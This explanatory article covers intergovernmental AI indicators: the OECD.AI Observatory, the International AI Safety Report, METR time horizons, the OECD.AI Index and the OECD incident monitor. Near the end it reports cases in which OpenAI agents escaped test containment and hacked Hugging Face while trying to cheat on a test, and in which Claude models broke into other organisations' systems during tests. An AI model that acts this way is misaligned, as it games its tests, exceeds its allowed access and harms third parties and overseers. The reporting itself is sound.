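# Intergovernmental AI Indicators: The OECD.AI Observatory and the International AI Safety Report

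## What the two projects are and what an AI indicator measures

The OECD.AI Policy Observatory and the *International AI Safety Report* are the two main projects through which governments jointly track artificial intelligence (AI). The Observatory is a public website with databases on AI policy, investment, research and incidents. The Safety Report is a long review of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do and the risks they pose. A large team of researchers has written two full editions so far.

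The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, based in Paris. It compiles comparable statistics, studies policy and drafts standards, most of which are not legally binding on its members. It adopted one of these standards, the AI Principles, in 2019 and set up the Observatory a year later to help countries carry them out. According to the OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, the site lets governments compare their AI policies and learn from each other.

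The Safety Report began with a summit on AI safety that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for governments, AI companies and researchers. The governments there commissioned a scientific assessment. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the OECD, nominate experts who comment on drafts. The report covers general-purpose AI, which the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

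| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD countries adopt the AI Principles |
| June 2019 | G20 leaders endorse principles drawn from the OECD's |
| February 2020 | The OECD launches the AI Policy Observatory |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; governments order the Safety Report |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full edition of the Safety Report |
| February 2025 | Paris summit |
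| October and November 2025 | Two Key Updates, short reports between full editions |
| February 2026 | Second full edition; summit in India |

### Six kinds of indicator

Nobody can measure AI progress or AI risk directly, so both projects rely on indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity or rating, reported repeatedly or in a comparable form, that stands for some aspect of AI progress, use, risk or policy. The indicators fall into six kinds, and the first five roughly follow the order in which a new technology develops and spreads.

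The first kind of indicator measures inputs, which are the computing power, money and data used to build AI. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Training compute is a narrower input indicator that counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. It captures less than it used to because a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

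Capability indicators record what the finished systems can do under test. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026 says that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Adoption indicators measure how many people use the systems. The report gives a figure of at least 700 million people a week, with rates above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

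Indicators of incidents and harms are attempts to count the cases where something goes wrong once an AI system is in use. The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor to do this. The fifth kind of indicator covers policy activity. The Observatory collects laws, strategies and official programmes in a database it developed with the European Commission. This kind also includes voluntary company commitments, such as the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025.

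Forecasts differ from other indicators because they put a number on something that has not happened. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best AI system would complete about half the time by the end of the year. Cotra's middle guess was a task that takes a human 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

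### Benchmarks and how they wear out

Most capability indicators start from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A fixed test makes models comparable, but once the best models solve nearly everything in it, their scores bunch at the top and the benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one. This is called saturation, and it happens faster than it used to. Researchers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Forecasters also have little to extrapolate because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet built the benchmarks that would challenge the AIs of 2035.

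Data contamination is a separate problem from saturation because it makes scores too high rather than uninformative. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Test builders guard against this by keeping tasks private or writing new ones.

Scores are hard to interpret even on a new, clean benchmark. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that scores can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, since a small difference in score may reflect a very large difference in ability or almost none. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving.

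### How the time horizon works

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tried to avoid the problem by replacing the percentage score with a length of time. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the system runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart of time horizons a key reference for the Safety Report.

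*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, so that it runs about 30 times faster. A computer can mark every task.

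Professionals with about five years' experience on average then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The official length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not raise much. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

The AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. An agent here is a model plus the software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure, and success rates fell as tasks got longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve through these results:

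p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds two values for each agent, h and β. The value h is the 50% horizon, because when t equals h the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. The value β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

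Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β) when the curve uses natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, because the curves are shallow. A larger β would make the curve steeper and bring the two horizons closer together. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon were five times shorter, it would be about 22 minutes, and the same curve would still give the model a one-in-five chance of completing a nine-hour task.

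The slope is shallow partly because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the simplest version of this idea, a constant risk of failure for every minute of human task time, which makes the success rate fall exponentially with task length. On that assumption, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, as one would expect given that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for a machine. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches 80% success only at shorter lengths, where few tasks are impossible for it.

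The choice of success rate therefore matters a good deal in official texts. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At about the same time, Cotra put the 50% horizon of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly five hours. The two figures are compatible because "reliably" implies a success rate well above 50%.

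Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks that November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline figures: the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

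METR needed the longer tasks because its own test had too few of them to measure recent models precisely. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR insisting that people take the warning about an "extremely noisy" measurement literally.

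The human times are also a weak point. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in the enlarged suite, and most of those in the November 2026 suite are again estimates. The times also depend on who does the task. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

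Even the slope needs careful interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

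### Leading and lagging indicators

Many readers consult these figures to learn when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether an indicator moves before the event (a leading indicator) or after it (a lagging indicator).

Input indicators change first, because companies pay for chips and data centres before the models that run on them exist, but it is uncertain how much capability a given sum will buy. Capability scores measure this more directly, and researchers can obtain them as soon as they have access to a model. An incident is counted only after a system in use harms somebody and somebody else notices and records it. Laws usually come later still and depend on elections and parliamentary time. The number of AI laws could double in a year when the technology did not advance,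 because politicians were responding to the previous year's advances.

A capability scale also allows milestones to be set in advance. Kwa and colleagues chose a task of one working month (167 hours) and extended their trend to predict that AI would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The November 2026 figures would bring that forward, because going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or seven to eight months. *METR Time Horizons* goes further and uses the recent growth rate to estimate a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, even though it expects that rate to slow. Counts of laws or incidents can't be used this way, because no number of either marks the arrival of transformative AI.

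This reading assumes that test results carry over to ordinary work, but there is good evidence that they do so poorly. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that all six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that calls for judgement, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies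 observed.

On an exponential trend, the forty-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about a year and a half, because it is a little over five doublings at 3.6 months each. The dispute is over whether the horizon for real work grows as fast as the one for test tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, those with unclear feedback or changing conditions, but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026. Those figures cover a few months at one company, and the tasks people give an AI may themselves get harder as it improves. A longer series of data on actual use would settle more of this dispute than another benchmark, even though such data arrive late.

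## The OECD.AI Observatory: policy database, live data and country index

The Observatory grew out of a short legal text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 an OECD committee of government delegates, now the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to bring experts together to work out principles for AI. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used their conclusions to draft the Recommendation, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

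### The Recommendation as a mandate

Governments that adhere to an OECD Recommendation make a political commitment, not a legal one, and other adherents expect them to do their best to keep it. The AI Recommendation has five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, on matters such as human rights, transparency and safety. It also has five recommendations for governments, which are to invest in AI research, build up the data and computing power that AI needs, adapt regulation, prepare workers, and co-operate internationally.

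Under the last paragraph of the final recommendation, governments should encourage and use "internationally comparable indicators to measure AI research, development and deployment", and should gather evidence on how well they are carrying out the principles. A summary from the time, *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), shows that the original wording was "metrics" rather than "indicators", though the change makes no practical difference.

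The clause is therefore meant to compare countries and to check whether they keep their promises. Neither purpose requires measuring how capable AI systems are or how much harm they cause. The phrase "development and deployment" is broad enough to allow such measurement. The OECD has since added a monitor of AI incidents and hazards and a set of AI Capability Indicators, but the Observatory's core data are about what countries do.

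The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, mainly to clarify that it includes systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, environmental sustainability, and people's ability to override or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. The revised text also instructs the Digital Policy Committee to develop its "measurement framework" further and to report on the Recommendation within five years, by May 2029. After that, the committee must report at least once a decade.

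### From website to partnership

The Council, the OECD's governing body, had also told the committee to provide a forum where governments could exchange information on AI policy. The result was the Observatory, which the OECD launched on 27 February 2020, at the end of the first meeting of its new network of AI experts. In the OECD's account of the event, Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, said officials wanted it because anyone proposing a policy inside a government needs to be able to cite what other countries have done. Michael Schoenstein, a German official, was worried about definitions and said that without a common understanding of AI, "we don't know what we are measuring".

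The original site had four parts. One explained the AI Principles and gave practical guidance on them. Another collected material by policy area, such as jobs, health and transport. "Trends & data" held statistics from the OECD and its partners, and "Countries and initiatives" held the database of national policies. The OECD has since added dashboards for individual countries and a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy.

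The site has also gained support from more governments. Around the time of the launch, a group of OECD countries asked the organisation to host the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a coalition of governments that promotes responsible use of AI. The coalition and the OECD's own AI work later merged under the GPAI name, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. GPAI had 46 member countries by February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, compared with the OECD's 38.

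National delegates discuss drafts in the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and its Working Party on AI Governance, which dates from 2022. OECD staff write the papers, and the Secretary-General takes responsibility for publishing them, usually with a notice that the opinions are not necessarily those of member countries. Governments can thus object to a method before publication without having to endorse the resulting figures. This gives the staff some room to publish results that a member dislikes, although the same members will also review later drafts.

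### How policies enter the database

The policy database relies on countries and other interested organisations to enter their own strategies, policies and smaller initiatives and keep the entries current.

The advantage of self-reporting is that the people who run a programme know it well and can read its documents in the original language. But the entries also depend on those people's reporting habits. A ministry that wants to appear active has reason to list everything, while an understaffed one may leave out a programme or fail to record that it has closed. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that a country has no policy.

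For the same reason, a count of entries is a weak indicator. A single training course and a national strategy with a large budget could each be one entry, so a country could double its total without doing much more. An entry also records what a government set out to do, not what the policy achieved. The database works better as a reference. An official drafting rules on AI in hiring can look up who else has tried it and how, which is the use Yamada had in mind.

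### Where the live data come from

Official statistics on AI are slow to appear, so the Observatory takes much of its data from companies and research databases. The Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre, processes the data and builds the charts. An OECD methodological note from around 2021 describes nine partners. Two supply data on news coverage and Google searches. The other seven supply data on research, skills, software, jobs and investment, and each uses its own test for what counts as AI.

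| Partner | What it supplies | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Academic Graph | Research papers and patents | Software files the item under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" |
| Scopus (Elsevier) | Research papers | The paper matches a list of core AI keywords |
| LinkedIn | Skills, hiring and migration | Members list skills from a group that includes machine learning, data structures and Pandas |
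| Coursera | Learners' skills | AI together with related skills such as mathematics and statistics |
| GitHub | Public software projects | The project carries one of about 440 topic labels |
| Adzuna | Job advertisements in IT | The skills in the advert fall into an AI cluster |
| Preqin | Venture capital deals | The start-up builds AI systems or relies significantly on them |

These tests vary widely in strictness. Microsoft's scheme counted a paper on speech recognition or computer vision only if the software also classified it under AI or machine learning, so the OECD describes the totals as conservative. LinkedIn's group is much looser because it includes Pandas, a common tool for handling tables of data that many people use without ever having built an AI system.

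Only the Preqin data use the OECD's own legal definition of an AI system. Governments revised that definition in 2023, but this did not change how LinkedIn groups skills or how GitHub's users label their projects. The OECD acknowledges in its *Trends & data overview* that it and its partners are still working towards a shared understanding of AI. Until they have one, a trend within a single source is safer to use than a comparison between sources.

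### From raw records to national figures

The OECD must also choose how to assign these records to countries. It divides each research paper equally among its authors. If four authors work in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four-sixths of the paper, and China and France get one-sixth each. Papers from a multinational company go to the country of its headquarters, wherever the researchers work, so a paper from an American firm's laboratory in Zurich counts toward the American total.

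LinkedIn's measure of AI skills uses the 50 skills most characteristic of each occupation in a country, giving less weight to skills that are common everywhere. If four of the 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, AI skills have a "penetration" of 8% among that country's engineers. The OECD then divides a country's penetration by the average for a group of countries, across the same occupations, so that a country doesn't score highly merely because it has many engineers. A result of 1.5 means AI skills are one and a half times as common as in the comparison group.

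The measure works only where enough people use LinkedIn, so a country normally needs at least 100,000 members, covering at least 40% of its labour force, to be included. China, Germany and India fell short of 40%, but the OECD included them because of their economic importance and warned that their figures are less complete. LinkedIn's data on people moving between countries are even less complete. For 2015, they captured about 21% of the migration in the OECD's own statistics, with the best coverage for skilled workers moving between rich countries.

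For its jobs data, the Observatory processed about 125,000 Adzuna vacancies a week from 16 countries. Software matches the wording of each advert to Wikipedia articles, which exist in many languages, so German and Portuguese adverts for the same skill are counted the same way. It then sorts the skills into 16 categories, one of which is AI. The data cover only IT occupations, so they exclude a hospital's advert for radiologists who can work with AI and miss much of AI's spread into other occupations.

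The OECD's GitHub figures for past years can change from one update to the next. The OECD started from a list of over 500,000 public AI projects and dated each by its creation date, but it counts only projects that still exist when it queries the site. If a developer deletes a project from 2018, the total for 2018 falls. The figures also exclude code that companies keep private.

The Google data could mislead readers the most. The site charts interest in AI topics by country, but Google scales each country's searches separately, setting that country's peak at 100. The OECD's note warns that this makes comparisons between countries invalid, so the chart is useful only for tracking changes within one country.

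### When a partner's data end

The Observatory depends on outside companies for data, and it has already lost one source. When Microsoft's database of papers ended, the OECD moved to its successor, OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million publications. The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* describes the same test for AI papers as before, which should limit the break in the series. It also gives the same figure as the older note for the share of AI papers that list the author's institution, only about 51%. An identical percentage in two different databases is a little suspicious, and the OECD may have carried it over from the older note.

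The measure of quality did change. Microsoft ranked a paper by how influential its citing papers, authors and journals were. The OECD now uses a simpler score:

quality = citations / (upcoming year − year of publication)

A paper with a score of 0.828 or less is in the low category, and one with a score above 0.946 is in the high category. A calculation made in 2026 divides a 2024 paper's citations by three, so two citations give 0.67, which is low, and three give 1.0, which is high. Because citations come in whole numbers, no paper published since 2022 can fall in the medium category in that calculation. An indicator of a country's "high-quality" AI research may therefore depend on a single citation per paper.

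OpenAlex also shows a fall in publications in 2024, which the OECD attributes mostly to one-off changes in how the database gathers and classifies records. Someone who reads the chart without the OECD's note might conclude that AI research shrank that year.

New partners can replace old ones and also fill gaps. In 2026 OECD analysts used web traffic data from Similarweb to study who uses AI chatbots in different countries, a question none of the original partners could answer.

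### Venture capital

The investment series attracts the most attention. In a speech in India on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), Cormann reported that AI firms now receive 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion, up from 30% three years earlier. Firms in the United States account for 75% of the value of AI deals, or about $194 billion.

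These totals come from deal records kept by Preqin, a private data company. The OECD started with about 170,000 deals from 2012 to 2020 and classed 20,942 of them as investments in AI firms. It then removed 393 that only merged companies or passed money between investors, since these gave the start-up nothing to spend. Preqin's staff had identified most of the AI firms by hand. The OECD found the rest, mainly by searching company descriptions for keywords, and these firms received 16% of the money.

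In that period, 18% of deals for American start-ups and 63% of deals for Chinese ones had no published amount. Where it could, the OECD filled each gap with the median for deals in the same country, year and stage of funding. The estimates raised the American total by 5% and the Chinese total by 11%.

The Chinese figure looks small given that nearly two-thirds of the amounts were missing. If the OECD estimated almost all of the missing amounts, the average estimated deal was only about a fifteenth the size of the average reported one. That is plausible, because a few very large deals pull the average far above the median, and investors tend to announce deals of that size. But if some of the undisclosed Chinese deals were also large, using the median would understate them, and the gap between the two countries would look wider than it is.

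Venture capital is also only part of the money going into AI. In the same speech, Cormann put big technology companies' planned investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 at almost $750 billion, nearly three times the venture capital total. The series excludes these companies' own spending on data centres because they are not start-ups.

The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a broader method for countries in the European Union. It takes official figures for public and private spending on items such as software, equipment and training, and multiplies each by an estimate of the share that goes to AI. For example, if a country hypothetically spent €10 billion on software and the AI share were 5%, the estimate would be €500 million. The method includes investment that does not go to start-ups. Its weakness is that analysts have to infer the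 AI share from patents, university programmes and workforce statistics.

### The OECD.AI Index

Governments wanted something simpler than so many charts, and on 19 February 2026 the OECD published the OECD.AI Index. The OECD's summary (2026) presents it as a way to measure "national AI capabilities". The phrase refers to how well a country is equipped to develop and govern AI, not to what AI systems can do.

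The Index has five components, which match the five recommendations to governments:

- investing in AI research and development;
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI;
- shaping the policy environment;
- building skills and preparing for changes in the labour market;
- international co-operation.

Each component splits into sub-components, each with one or more indicators. Some of the 28 indicators come from the Observatory's existing data and others are new. The technical paper on the Index (OECD, 2026) describes how the staff harmonised the data, filled in missing values, put the indicators on a common scale, and weighted and combined them.

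The common scale is necessary because nobody can add research papers per million people to a percentage of workers with AI skills. Statisticians call this step normalisation. One widely used version gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the others in proportion:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

On a scale like this, a country's score can fall when its own performance has improved, simply because the leader improved more.

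A weighted average then combines the scores. The weights depend on a judgement about what matters, and small changes to them can alter which country ranks first. The following example uses two imaginary countries with invented scores out of 100.

| Component (invented scores) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 80 | 50 |
| Ecosystem | 60 | 60 |
| Policy environment | 50 | 60 |
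| Skills and labour market | 40 | 70 |
| International co-operation | 50 | 50 |
| Average with equal weights | 56 | 58 |
| Average with research counted twice | 60 | 56.7 |

With equal weights, each component makes up 20% of the result, and Country B leads. Country A overtakes B once research makes up more than a quarter of the total. Counting research twice raises its share to a third, which puts A ahead.

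Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose Country B had never collected figures on skills, and the statisticians filled the gap with 55, the average from other countries. B's result under equal weights would drop from 58 to 55, and A would lead although nothing had changed in either country.

### What the Index found and what it leaves out

The OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024. A Ukrainian summary, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), reports large differences between countries and between components, and reports that the OECD checked how robust and sensitive the results were. Such checks can show whether a country's position depends on one debatable choice, but they cannot settle which weights are right, because that depends on what a government wants from its AI policy. A gap between components is more useful to a minister than an overall score because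 it points to something the country could work on.

The OECD does not intend the Index as a ranking or as an absolute measure of how fully a country has carried out the Recommendation. It also advises care when comparing scores from different years, because the indicators and data may change, and a country's score might rise only because the OECD found a better source.

The OECD's original plans for the Index were more ambitious. According to an earlier planning page, *AI Index*, it would cover as many countries as possible, have a "government-endorsed methodology", and be ready for the 2024 review of the Recommendation. The Index came out 21 months after ministers adopted the revised Recommendation. National delegates heard about the method and results five times, but the paper was published under the Secretary-General's responsibility. The Index currently covers only the OECD's 38 members,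 which excludes China and India. The OECD hopes to extend it to GPAI members and other adherents as data allow.

The plan was also to build on all ten parts of the Recommendation, but the published version focuses on the five recommendations to governments and has no separate components for the five principles. Research, skills and policies are easier to count than fairness, transparency or safety. As a result, the Index can show that a country has invested heavily in AI and adopted the policies it promised, even if the AI systems used there treat people unfairly.

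*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, is more openly competitive. It ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, using weights chosen by a panel of experts. Experts from the same institute also advised the OECD on its Index. The main difference between the two projects is political, because a university can rank governments more easily than an organisation can rank its own members.

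Calling the Index something other than a ranking probably won't stop people from using it as one, since any journalist can sort countries scored on the same scale. The more serious danger is that governments will do whatever raises their score, such as announcing another strategy, when less visible work like training inspectors would do more good. The OECD responds that the Index does not prescribe policies and that readers should interpret it in light of each country's circumstances and priorities. That is a reasonable defence of the Index's intended use, but a finance minister given a single number may not consider that context.

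The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which followed later in 2026, is meant to help governments address the weaknesses they find. Cormann had promised an interactive tool with a collection of good practices from around the world, so that governments could see how others had dealt with theirs.

### National effort and the pace of AI

These data give a good picture of national effort. They show which governments have strategies, where AI researchers publish, which labour markets have demand for AI skills, and how much of the world's venture capital goes to one country. No other official source combines so much of this information, and the flaws in individual series matter less when several series support the same conclusion.

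The Observatory's country figures are much less useful for tracking how fast AI itself is improving, mainly because they count by country. When a company in California releases a better model, people in Lisbon can often use it the same day, even though Portugal's research, investment and policy figures have not changed. The counts also give a routine paper and a major discovery much the same weight, and the companies with the strongest systems can keep their most important work out of public databases.

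The delay in publication makes the problem worse. The Index's most recent results cover 2024 but came out in February 2026. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, the length of task that the best AI systems could complete grew about ninefold between the end of 2024 and publication.

Venture capital is the partial exception, because investors pay in advance for progress they expect. AI's share doubled in three years, which shows that their expectations rose sharply. But investors can be wrong, and they can move money into AI because other sectors look worse. The figure is therefore better evidence of what investors believed in 2025 than of what the technology could do.

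## The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards

Besides figures on research, investment and policy, the Observatory has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which covers what goes wrong when people build and use AI. The monitor entered its first phase in 2023. Software compiles it from news reports, and the public can search the results. By 2 December 2026 it held about 19,565 entries.

### Agreeing on what to count

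The OECD first had to decide what an AI incident is. Its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* surveyed existing definitions and drew on workshops with outside experts. National delegates in the Digital Policy Committee approved it in October 2023. An expert group then defined the OECD's own terms, which the committee approved in March 2024. Two members of the group, from the Digital Safety Research Institute, had helped develop the independent AI Incident Database.

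According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
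- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. When a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, the event is an incident if a patient falls ill as a result, and a hazard if a pharmacist catches the mistake in time. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds more severe levels. A serious incident involves grave harm, such as a death, and an AI disaster is more severe than that. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, a serious hazard could plausibly lead to either.

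These definitions are broad. A copyright violation and a fatal accident each count as one incident, and the word "plausibly" sets no minimum probability for a hazard.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries are comparable. The monitor already uses some of them, including the country, the industry and the people affected. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using the same framework.

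### From news article to entry

The monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that collects articles from around the world and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD gives inconsistent figures for the scale of this collection, citing 150,000 articles a day in its methodology but 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day in its launch announcement.

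Since November 2024 the process has had five steps:

1. The OECD retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
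3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in highly ranked outlets. It also fills in the type of harm, severity, sector and other details.
5. Software converts the summary into a list of numbers and finds the ten existing entries whose lists are most similar. The o3-mini model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

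The committee's delegates approved the definitions, but the method doesn't require anyone to approve individual entries, so a government can't delay an embarrassing one. The disadvantage is that nobody checks the facts, and the OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information.

The documentation has also fallen behind the software. Explanations on recent entries refer to the categories "complementary information" and "beneficial use", which the published method does not include. The method gives the daily yield as about 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure is closer to the current rate. The total was about 19,438 on an OECD page whose latest entry was from 27 November 2026, so it grew by 127 in five days, or about 25 a day.

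The 20 most recent entries on the live page, all from 1 and 2 December, are ten incidents and ten hazards. Eight of the hazards are warnings, advice or forecasts, including Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction, a Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes, and a credit-rating agency's stress test. Three of the incidents are lawsuits, although a lawsuit only alleges harm. Another incident is the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic agreed to in 2025. The monitor dates it 2 December 2026 because the story had returned to the news.

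### One break-in, twelve entries

A well-known case shows how much the monitor's fifth step matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The monitor has at least 12 entries that cover the break-in wholly or partly, dated from 20 July to 6 September.

The monitor recorded the attack on Hugging Face promptly. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and one day before OpenAI took responsibility. The next day's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), named OpenAI and explained that its models were trying to cheat on a test. The classifier treated Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, which is debatable, and gave the event the ordinary severity label of "AI incident".

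Later entries are less reliable. The summary in the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates it to 11 to 13 July. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the incident to the trial of a feature that lets an AI work unsupervised for days. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the case with others involving Meta and Anthropic.

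The monitor's design makes such duplicates likely. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the software may treat later coverage as a separate event. The monitor will therefore tend to count a big story several times if it stays in the news for weeks.

The AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, works differently from the OECD's monitor. People submit reports, and human editors decide which incident each belongs to. Its *Incident 1604* (2026) is a single entry for the Hugging Face case, with 12 reports attached. The entry's editor dated the incident 11 July and wrote a timeline that runs to 25 September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of the attack.

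The databases differ in the opposite direction on another case. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is a single entry covering all three, and a second entry in September covers them again. The AI Incident Database numbers individual break-ins separately, including 1627 for one by Claude Opus 4.7 and 1628 for one by Claude Mythos 5. One database's total therefore cannot be converted into the other's at a fixed rate.

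The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database, which added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026). At 25 entries a day, the monitor would add about 2,300 in three months. Duplicates and warnings explain some of the difference, but automation also lets the OECD cover far more of the world's news than a small group of editors can read. The timing of the editors' work also distorts the database's count. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some incidents in each batch surfaced late or waited to be processed.

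### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

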